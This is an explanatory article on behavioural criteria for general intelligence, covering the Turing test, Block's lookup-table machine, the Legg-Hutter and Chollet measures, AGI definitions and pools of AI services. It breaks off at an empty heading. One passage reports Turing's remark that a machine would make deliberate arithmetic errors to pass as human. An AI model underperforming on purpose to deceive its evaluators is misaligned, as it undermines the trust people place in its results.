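# Behavioural criteria for general intelligence and systems of coordinated AI services

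## What it means to judge intelligence by behaviour

General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, an open-ended range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with that ability, and most writers require it to handle about the range of cognitive tasks that humans can do. People disagree about how to recognise such a system. Some philosophers and engineers use a behavioural criterion, which judges intelligence only by what a system does or could do, given its inputs. Others think that how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

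Suppose a company runs a pool of AI programs. One does physics, one holds conversations, one designs spacecraft and one builds new AI systems, but none does all four. A customer can still get competent work from the pool in any of these fields, and the program that builds AI systems can often build one to handle requests outside them. Is the pool generally intelligent?

Two people can both deny that a pool of AI services is generally intelligent, but for different reasons. One suspects that the programs only look up stored answers, which she doesn't count as intelligence, however good the answers are. She rejects the behavioural standard itself, so she would say the same of a single program that did all four jobs. The other accepts the standard but doesn't think it applies to a collection. He says no because nothing in the pool behaves in all four ways, and he would change his mind if a single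 model did.

Judging intelligence by behaviour raises the questions of whether it matters how a system produces its answers and whether a collection of systems can be intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that internal processing matters, using an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence can belong to a coordinated set of AI services, meaning tasks that AI systems perform for a person or another program. The two claims are logically independent, so a reader can accept either, both or neither.

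### The Turing test

The best-known behavioural criterion comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it with a game. Answering the question would have required him to define "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed the definitions, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

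Turing's imitation game starts with three people: a man, a woman, and an interrogator in another room who knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks written questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

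The typewriter hides looks and voices, and so draws what Turing called a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The questions can cover almost any subject. His samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer he printed for the sum, 105,621, is wrong by a hundred. Whether or not he meant the error as a joke, he wrote later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

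Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, these figures are part of the forecast, not a pass mark, and anyone who runs the test can adjust its length and the success rate required to pass.

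The philosopher Keith Gunderson doubted in 1964 that conversation is a test of *general* intelligence. He compared Turing to a salesman whose "all-purpose" vacuum cleaner turns out only to suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation under determined questioning draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games, some politics and much else, so a machine that excelled at it would have a wide range of other abilities. That seems right for abilities that show up in talk. It is less convincing for designing the pool's spacecraft, because a machine could talk well about heat shields for an hour and still be unable to design one that survives re-entry.

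### What a pass would prove

What a machine's passing a behavioural test shows depends on whether the criterion is read as a definition, a sufficient condition or a source of evidence. If it is a definition, a machine is intelligent if and only if it would pass. If it is a sufficient condition, any machine that passes is intelligent, but one that fails may or may not be. On the most modest reading, a pass is fallible evidence. It raises the probability that the machine is intelligent by an amount that depends on how hard the test was, and later findings can lower that probability again.

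Block described the definition as a popular way of construing Turing's proposal, but it fits Turing's own words badly. Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, but answered that if a machine did play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled" by it. This answer works only if passing the test is enough to show thinking and failing it does not rule thinking out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly says that he treated success as sufficient but not necessary for thinking. On BBC radio in 1952, in a remark quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said more bluntly that he did not want to define thinking and did not see that anyone needed to agree on a definition.

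The evidential reading also has some support, because Turing's forecast is about averages and percentages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a given level of success should raise our confidence that the machine is intelligent by some amount, although Turing never said how much.

These differences matter when answering objections. Suppose a machine's moral principles forbid it to lie. Whenever the interrogator asks "Are you a machine?", it answers yes and fails the test, however able it is. This example refutes the definition, because the machine is intelligent but does not pass. It does not refute the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence, because that claim does not cover machines that fail. It also leaves room to treat a pass as evidence, since a machine can lack that evidence of intelligence and have plenty of others.

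A crude program, such as the ELIZA program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, could pass one short test by luck. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning a stock question. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. If a program like ELIZA once fooled a careless interrogator, the definition and the sufficient condition would both be false, at least for a test that short. The evidential reading would survive, because on that reading one brief pass is only weak evidence of intelligence. More runs, with longer questioning by better interrogators, can make passing by luck as improbable as one likes.

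In 2014, a program named Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at one competition, and some people claimed it had passed the Turing test. PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these trials were very small and that neither gave strong reason to expect the same result with an average interrogator.

Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, observed that philosophers conventionally consider the test hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence. Yet if a machine did pass a full-fledged test, refusing to call it intelligent would look like mere "orneriness". These reactions are compatible if passing is treated as evidence of intelligence, because a hard enough test could leave almost no reasonable doubt without being a proof.

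### What a system does, would do and could do

A behavioural criterion also has to specify which behaviour counts. The simplest choice is the system's actual behaviour when tested. Block pointed out that if we define intelligence this way, the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by accident or failed for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

The usual fix is to talk about dispositions. A disposition concerns what a system *would* do, so a system can have a disposition to pass a test that nobody ever gives it. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list, perhaps infinite, of conditional statements: if the system receives input *i*₁, it gives output *o*₁; if it receives *i*₂, it gives *o*₂; and so on.

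A system's capacities concern what it *could* do. The conditionals that describe them include the system's internal state as well as its input: if it is in internal state *s*ₐ and input *i*ₐ occurs, it gives output *o*ₐ. A paralysed person has no disposition to answer questions well, nor does a machine whose programming makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. Both still have the capacity, because they would give good answers in a different internal state, one with working muscles or a different belief. For some machines, the difference in state may be as small as an intact fuse.

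Block used this distinction to make the behaviourist position as strong as he could before attacking it. On this version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", so the verdict no longer depends on how shrewd the interrogator is or which questions come up. The behaviourist still needs a definition of "sensible" that doesn't presuppose intelligence. Block doubted that anyone could supply one, but granted for the sake of argument that it could be done.

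However, "could" should not cover abilities that someone would gain only by being rebuilt. Block remarked in a footnote that with enough surgery Jimmy Carter might have acquired a womb, but it does not follow that the actual Carter can give birth.

Suppose the pool of programs contains nothing that translates Hungarian, but its fourth program could build a translator within a few days. One can argue over whether the pool can already translate Hungarian or can only acquire the ability. The distinction hardly matters for general intelligence, because learning to perform a task counts along with performing it. But if the company's engineers have to write the translator, the ability belongs to the pool and the engineers together, and the case for calling the pool itself general is weaker.

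### Looking inside, at causes only

Functionalism falls between judging a system by its behaviour alone and judging it by the details of its machinery. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role: what brings it about, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour results. They therefore look inside a system, but only at its causal organisation. Functionalism is attractive partly because it avoids a problem that simple behaviourism has with desires. A man who wants an ice cream will take the one on offer only if he recognises it as an ice cream and does not suspect a trick, so no list of inputs and outputs can capture his desire without mentioning his beliefs. Functionalists can mention them because they treat beliefs and desires as parts of one causal network. They do not care whether the network is made of neurons or circuits. Philosophers disagree about whether it could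 be made of many separate agents and still be one mind.

### Capability without the rest

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "intelligence" in different senses. Block used it to mean having thought or reason, which dull people have as well as bright ones. He also noticed that many computer scientists meant something narrower. They wanted machines that could reason and solve problems, and had no interest in making machines that believe, desire or feel. Intelligence in this narrower sense is capability, and a claim about a machine's capability leaves open other questions, such as whether it has beliefs, desires or feelings.

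Examiners often judge understanding by behaviour. They use the oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate has merely learnt something "parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Most people would say that a candidate who could keep this up understood the poem. But Block described a person who knows only English and has memorised suitable replies in Chinese, so he can give the right answers without understanding any of them.

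A machine's capability can be judged without settling whether it is conscious. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He said the same is true of other people, but everyone follows the "polite convention" that other people think. He allowed that there was some mystery about consciousness, but did not believe that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

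A system can also be intelligent without having open-ended goals. Drexler gives the example of a translation program, which would translate better with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but could have that knowledge without trying to bring about anything in the world beyond the next translation. It need not be a utility-maximising agent, a system whose choices can be described as maximising the expected value of one function over outcomes. Drexler accepts that organisations and some advanced AI agents may be drawn towards open-ended goals, but he claims that a high level of intelligence does not by itself draw a system towards them.

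Finally, passing a behavioural test does not show that whatever passed is a single mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two people taking turns at the keyboard could pass the Turing test, and that this would be a poor reason to say their minds had joined into a collective one. The example has less force against the pool, partly because the question there is about abilities and not minds. Also, either person could have passed alone, so their success gives no reason to credit the pair, whereas none of the pool's programs can do all four jobs alone. If anything has the ability to do them all, it is the pool.

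## Measures of general intelligence that look only at behaviour

Judging intelligence by behaviour lets other people check the result, because testers can set a task and score the answer without first agreeing on what understanding is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also respond to the objection that a machine could perform well without really understanding anything. They argue that if understanding would improve performance at some task, a broad enough test will include that task, and a machine without understanding will score lower on it. If understanding would make no difference to performance at any task, its absence has no practical consequences, and they were not sure how anyone would define it.

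This argument depends on a very broad test, because a narrow one could leave out the tasks on which understanding helps. Legg and Hutter therefore kept the definition of intelligence separate from any particular test of it, and compared this to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the property strictly and accept that a test can only sample it.

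A behavioural criterion also need not favour machines that resemble people. Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people are slow to see intelligence in anything unlike themselves. Companies, markets and science as an institution adapt and achieve goals in many settings, and so meet common definitions of intelligence, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. A standard that looks only at behaviour can judge such collections fairly, but how fairly depends on the tasks. In the Turing test, for example, a machine can do better by making human mistakes. Legg and Hutter describe a person who failed the test because the judge thought no human being would know that much about Shakespeare.

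Most people also want or fear AI for what it does. A customer who orders a spacecraft wants one that survives re-entry, and a cyberattack does the same damage whether one model or twenty planned it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises policymakers to watch for three abilities in particular: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research that needs no human help.

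### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed about seventy published definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

In this framework, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Rewards let the tester set a goal without using language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog.

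An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a choice of action. The choice may be partly random.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
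- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

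There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under this weighting.

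The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter describe a crude learning program that would score higher. It records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever worked best. It would play chess badly, but it would learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

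### Two specialists and a router

As a toy example, suppose we apply the formula to a system of three programs, and there are only two environments, a coin game with a weight of 0.5 and a maze with a weight of 0.25. One program plays the coin game perfectly and is useless in the maze, and the reverse is true of the second. The third program, the router, can't play either. Its only job is to choose which specialist should take over, which it does correctly 90 per cent of the time.

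| Agent | Coin game (weight 0.5) | Maze (weight 0.25) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maze specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Router with both specialists | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| One model, 0.9 at both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

The combination scores higher than either specialist and the same as a single model that earns 0.9 in both environments. The formula has no term for architecture, and π can be any rule that turns histories into actions, including a router with two specialists.

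The combined system's score depends, however, on how well its router chooses between the specialists. A router that chose at random would score 0.375, which is worse than the coin specialist alone. The router has to choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time to beat the coin specialist. The framework does not label the environments, so the router has to work out from observations and rewards whether it is facing coins or a maze. Some of the system's intelligence therefore lies in the coordination.

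Legg and Hutter once objected to a collection of specialised algorithms because it could do so little. They were discussing a proposal to measure machines by IQ tests, and pointed out that IQ tests rest on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a set of tricks for IQ questions. A machine that was just such a set might identify patterns in shapes, predict number sequences and solve verbal analogies, earning a respectable IQ, and be almost useless at anything else. A collection that did well in a wide range of environments would score well on Legg and Hutter's own measure.

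Both men have since taken collectives more seriously as a route to powerful AI. They co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that lists large groups of AI agents as one of four possible paths from human-level AGI to superintelligence.

### Problems with the weights

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment and no tester can try an agent in infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting each result by the length of the program describing the environment. They also considered replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that takes running time into account. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked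 on approximating the measure and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward.

Another problem is that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, even though it alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits. In the toy case, suppose another machine made the maze simpler than the coin game, so that their weights swapped. The coin specialist's score would fall to 0.25, the maze specialist's would rise to 0.5, and the router's would stay at 0.675 because it is equally good at both. This fits Legg and Hutter's expectation that, among simple reference machines, the choice would matter little for highly capable agents. They admitted they had no elegant way to pick a single machine.

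A more serious difficulty is that a task's simplicity is a poor guide to its importance. If spacecraft design takes 100 more bits to describe than the coin game, it gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. An agent could fail at nearly everything people would pay for and lose very little of its score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Such a weighting weakens one of the main reasons for judging by behaviour, which was that people care about behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar position. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting.

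Chollet thought the idea of a universal scale was a mistake. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can be better than another only over a particular range of problems. The theorem does not apply to the formula for universal intelligence, because the formula weights problems unequally, but its results then depend heavily on those weights. Chollet preferred to choose the range openly, and chose the tasks that matter to humans.

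"On the Measure of Intelligence" compares general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and performance in one sport predicts performance in others, but even a fit person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms.

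### How to buy a high score

Chollet's best-known objection is to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, an engineer can build knowledge into a chatbot by specifying a reply to each expected question, but the replies then reflect only the engineer's intelligence.

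To show how training data can have the same effect, he described a program that stores situations together with the right action for each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. Developers can generate unlimited examples of play in a video game, so with enough storage the program could master any such game without getting better at anything else. The program resembles the lookup table in Block's argument, but it can also handle inputs that differ slightly from those it has stored.

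Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

With people, skill is much better evidence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learnt it, and the ability to learn chess would also help with many other things. That inference fails for a machine whose developers supplied the skill in some other way. Chollet's proposal is to measure the learning directly. A system is intelligent, on his account, to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently, and each task contributes to its score roughly as follows:

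skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty in terms of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of the information in that program that the system already had before training. Experience is the relevant, new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that cannot be derived from the initial system and the simplest solution to the training examples combined. If that simplest solution also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet then averages over possible courses of training and over tasks, weighting each task by how much people value it.

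Suppose a quick learner and a slow learner reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so a customer who meets them only after training can't tell them apart. Each started with a tenth of the information it needed, so its priors are 0.1. The quick learner needed experience worth 0.2, and the slow one 0.9. Leaving out the factors they share, the quick learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the slow one scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6.

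The formula is not strictly a behavioural criterion. Two systems could respond identically to every future input and still get different scores, because one began with the answers and the other worked them out from a few examples. Calculating the priors requires examining the system's initial state. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is still a behavioural test. He tried to control priors and experience through its design, so that the examiner only has to look at the answers. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for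 them. The tasks draw only on knowledge that humans seem to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest version, counts the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact and compares that with the number humans need.

Legg and Hutter had already argued against building efficiency into the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But their argument concerns efficient use of hardware, whereas Chollet's formula measures efficient use of information. Like Chollet, they thought that learning quickly matters, and universal intelligence already rewards it, because a slow learner gets less reward while it learns. The two measures differ mainly in how they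 treat knowledge that a system has from the start. Universal intelligence fully counts any performance that comes from this knowledge, even if the system is a gigantic lookup table, while Chollet's formula lowers the system's score for having it.

The better measure depends on what one wants to know. Chollet himself called performance a perfectly good measure when the task is all one wants from a system. A customer who wants a spacecraft can learn most of what she needs to know from the system's performance. But performance is a much weaker guide to how the system would handle a request that nobody had planned for, and a claim to *general* intelligence is mostly a claim about such requests.

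On Chollet's account, whether the pool of AI programs from the previous section counts as intelligent depends on only one of the four programs. He distinguishes a system that acquires skills from the "skill programs" it produces, which are no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. If the physics, conversation and spacecraft programs have stopped learning, they are skill programs. The program that builds new AI systems might count as intelligent if it can turn a little information about a new task into a program that performs it. Drexler's case for AI services rests on a related distinction between learning and competence.

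### Three working definitions of AGI

AI companies and researchers rarely use either formula to define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This counts only work that people pay for, and requires most of that work rather than all of it, so a system may be hopeless at some jobs and still qualify. The definition doesn't limit the number of parts and even uses the plural, "systems". The pool would still have to be highly autonomous, though, and it might not be if a person had to break every order into pieces and hand them out. In one way, the standard is far above human level, because no individual outperforms other people at most kinds of work.

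"Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how many tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Morris and colleagues classed the Go-playing system AlphaGo as virtuoso but narrow, and the leading chatbots of the time as emerging AGI.

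This definition also allows gaps, because a general system at a given level has to reach the threshold on only most cognitive tasks. It is the most explicit of the three about method. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), one of the definition's principles is that AGI depends on what a system can do, not on how it does it. On that principle, a set of narrow systems at the virtuoso level would be a virtuoso AGI if together they covered most tasks and something sent each task to the right system.

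The framework has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five degrees. Five degrees would suit a growing pool of services better, since adding one more service seems unlikely to turn a narrow pool into a general one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its aim is to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The paper takes its tasks from psychology and derives ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests and divides human cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Each of the ten is worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory,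 storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The tests include recalling the plot of a film, keeping to a beat and moving a pointer quickly, but leave out physical skill and specialist professional knowledge.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, so any gap rules it out. Below that, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so the total can hide a severe gap.

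*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this way of adding up scores. It argues that a measure of general intelligence should penalise an extreme deficiency in one ability more heavily, because in humans such a deficiency usually causes serious trouble with much else. An ordinary average of GPT-5's ten results gives 57 per cent, but a geometric average, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root of the product, gives zero because one of the results is zero.

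It is harder to say whether a multi-part system could meet the Hendrycks definition. The tests score what a system does, so a pool of programs could take them. But Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of "compensatory strategies", which let a system complete a task without the ability that humans would use for it. Suppose the pool contains a database that records every conversation and a program that searches it. People could agree about every answer the pool gives and still disagree about whether it can store long-term memories or is only compensating for being unable to. Behaviour alone will not settle the matter unless searching a database leads to different mistakes from remembering as humans do.

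Whether a system counts as generally intelligent therefore depends partly on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, warns that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. It also warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow, because a test built on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", tries to avoid both problems by testing systems across a range of cognitive abilities and comparing their results with human performance.

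### Has AGI arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does and that "the evidence is clear". Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that all four, who work at its San Diego campus, believe AGI is already here. They start from the Turing test, which they describe as a way of asking whether machines could show the flexible, general competence of human thought, and conclude that the answer now "looks like 'yes'".

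Only four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57 per cent. The two groups looked at different behaviour. A model that can hold an excellent conversation today but remembers nothing of it next week loses little in a short Turing test, but a tenth of the marks in the Hendrycks scheme.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argued in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with an isolated individual leaves out much of what makes people intelligent. This makes the standard harder for a machine to meet, but it also makes it harder to dismiss a pool of AI services for being a collection, since on their view human intelligence is collective too.

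On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more cautious claim about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he told a news conference that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". This is a guess about how people will later judge the model, and it doesn't specify which definition of AGI they would use.

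His strongest evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 99.9 per cent, or 62.7 per cent with different software around the model. Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the test, called the model a "meaningful step change" but would not call it AGI. The foundation had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

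Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, doubted some of the other figures. OpenAI had revised several after the launch, cutting Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent before changing it back. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the highest score. Such a score may show what a model could do in the best conditions, but customers also need to know how it would perform in ordinary use.

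For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a system counts as AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that AI systems can excel at some tasks while performing badly at others, so there is no clear point at which a system becomes AGI. A system that fails to qualify because it can't fold clothes could still threaten national security.

Almost everyone in this dispute judges AI by what it does, and they disagree about which tasks to set and how to score them. A critic could object to the whole method. She might say that we shouldn't treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next fragment of text. We do know more about the models in this respect, but to show that they lack intelligence, she would also have to explain why producing the right behaviour by prediction doesn't count.

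## Block's argument that internal processing matters

In 1981, Block defended psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could respond identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. To support this view, Block described an example in which the right behaviour comes from a plainly wrong process.

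### Making the criterion harder to refute

Philosophers already had several arguments against behaviourism, but Block thought that none of them refuted a behavioural criterion for intelligence. One of them concerns perfect actors. Hilary Putnam had imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. We can also imagine people who feel no pain but pretend perfectly that they do, so being in pain can't be the same as having a disposition to wince and groan. This argument only partly applies to intelligence. An intelligent person can pretend to be stupid, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever they were asked, without being intelligent.

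Block's switch from dispositions to capacities stops the behavioural criterion from excluding intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. To refute this strengthened criterion, he needed an example of something that had the capacity to respond sensibly to anything said to it but had no intelligence.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began by pointing out that a typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible. There are finitely many of those too, so a very large team with enough time and money could in principle list them all. To keep the replies in character, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would at a teletype.

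The machine stores this list of strings and searches it. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. If the interrogator asks it to talk nonsense, it can do so because the programmers have already chosen suitable nonsense.

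This machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, has the capacity the criterion requires. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. All the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system comes up with its responses.

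Block denied that his argument depends on the principle that any machine's intelligence belongs to whoever built it. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own even if its parents worked hard to produce it.

The argument extends beyond conversation. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A Martian could receive only a finite number of different series in an hour, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each one. A robot with a long enough list could cook, drive or design spacecraft as well as a person, but on Block's view it would have no intelligence.

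### Ruling out one kind of process

If the argument succeeds, it shows that at least one kind of internal processing rules out intelligence, but not that intelligence requires any particular kind. Block was anxious to avoid the second conclusion, and again used Martians as his example. He imagined that we trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and that psychologists then discover their minds work very differently from ours. Perhaps humans reason directly in sentences of their own language, while Martians first translate everything into a logical notation. Block wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

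Block couldn't say much about what his machine was missing. He called it "richness" of information processing and suggested it might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. But a counterexample can succeed without a theory of what is missing. If someone's definition of life implies that paper clips are alive, we can reject the definition without having a better one.

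Psychologism therefore leaves open whether a pool of AI programs could be generally intelligent. If the programs work out their answers, Block's machine gives no reason to deny that the pool is intelligent or to prefer a single model.

### Chess by relay

In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. He plays black against the first and white against the second. Whenever the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move against the second, waits for the reply and copies it back into the first game. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones must either draw both games or win one and lose the other. He found this method in a comic book, and he needn't know anything about chess except how to move the pieces.

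Block concluded from the Jones example that any system's performance is misleading as evidence of its intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system. Jones may be a genius, but these games give us no reason to think so. Block also used the example to answer the charge that he was inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". People withdraw their praise when they find out how Jones played, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

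Like Block's machine, a two-way radio echoes human intelligence. It gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions and answers them. The radio itself has no capacity to reply, so it is not a counterexample to the capacity criterion. Block's machine is a counterexample because it can reply without its programmers, who finished their work before the interrogation began.

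The principle about echoes explains why the machine's performance shouldn't impress us, but Block's claim that the machine has no intelligence rests on how elementary its processing is. In a footnote, he imagined that a cosmic accident had produced the same machine. Its replies would then echo nobody, but it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be the same.

Shieber showed that the chess trick also works in the Turing test. He wrote a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Passing this way is no evidence that the program is intelligent, so an examiner needs to know what a system is connected to. Similarly, if a program forwards each physics question to a specialist program and returns the answer, its success is little evidence of its own grasp of physics, although it may be good evidence about the two programs together.

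### Too big to build

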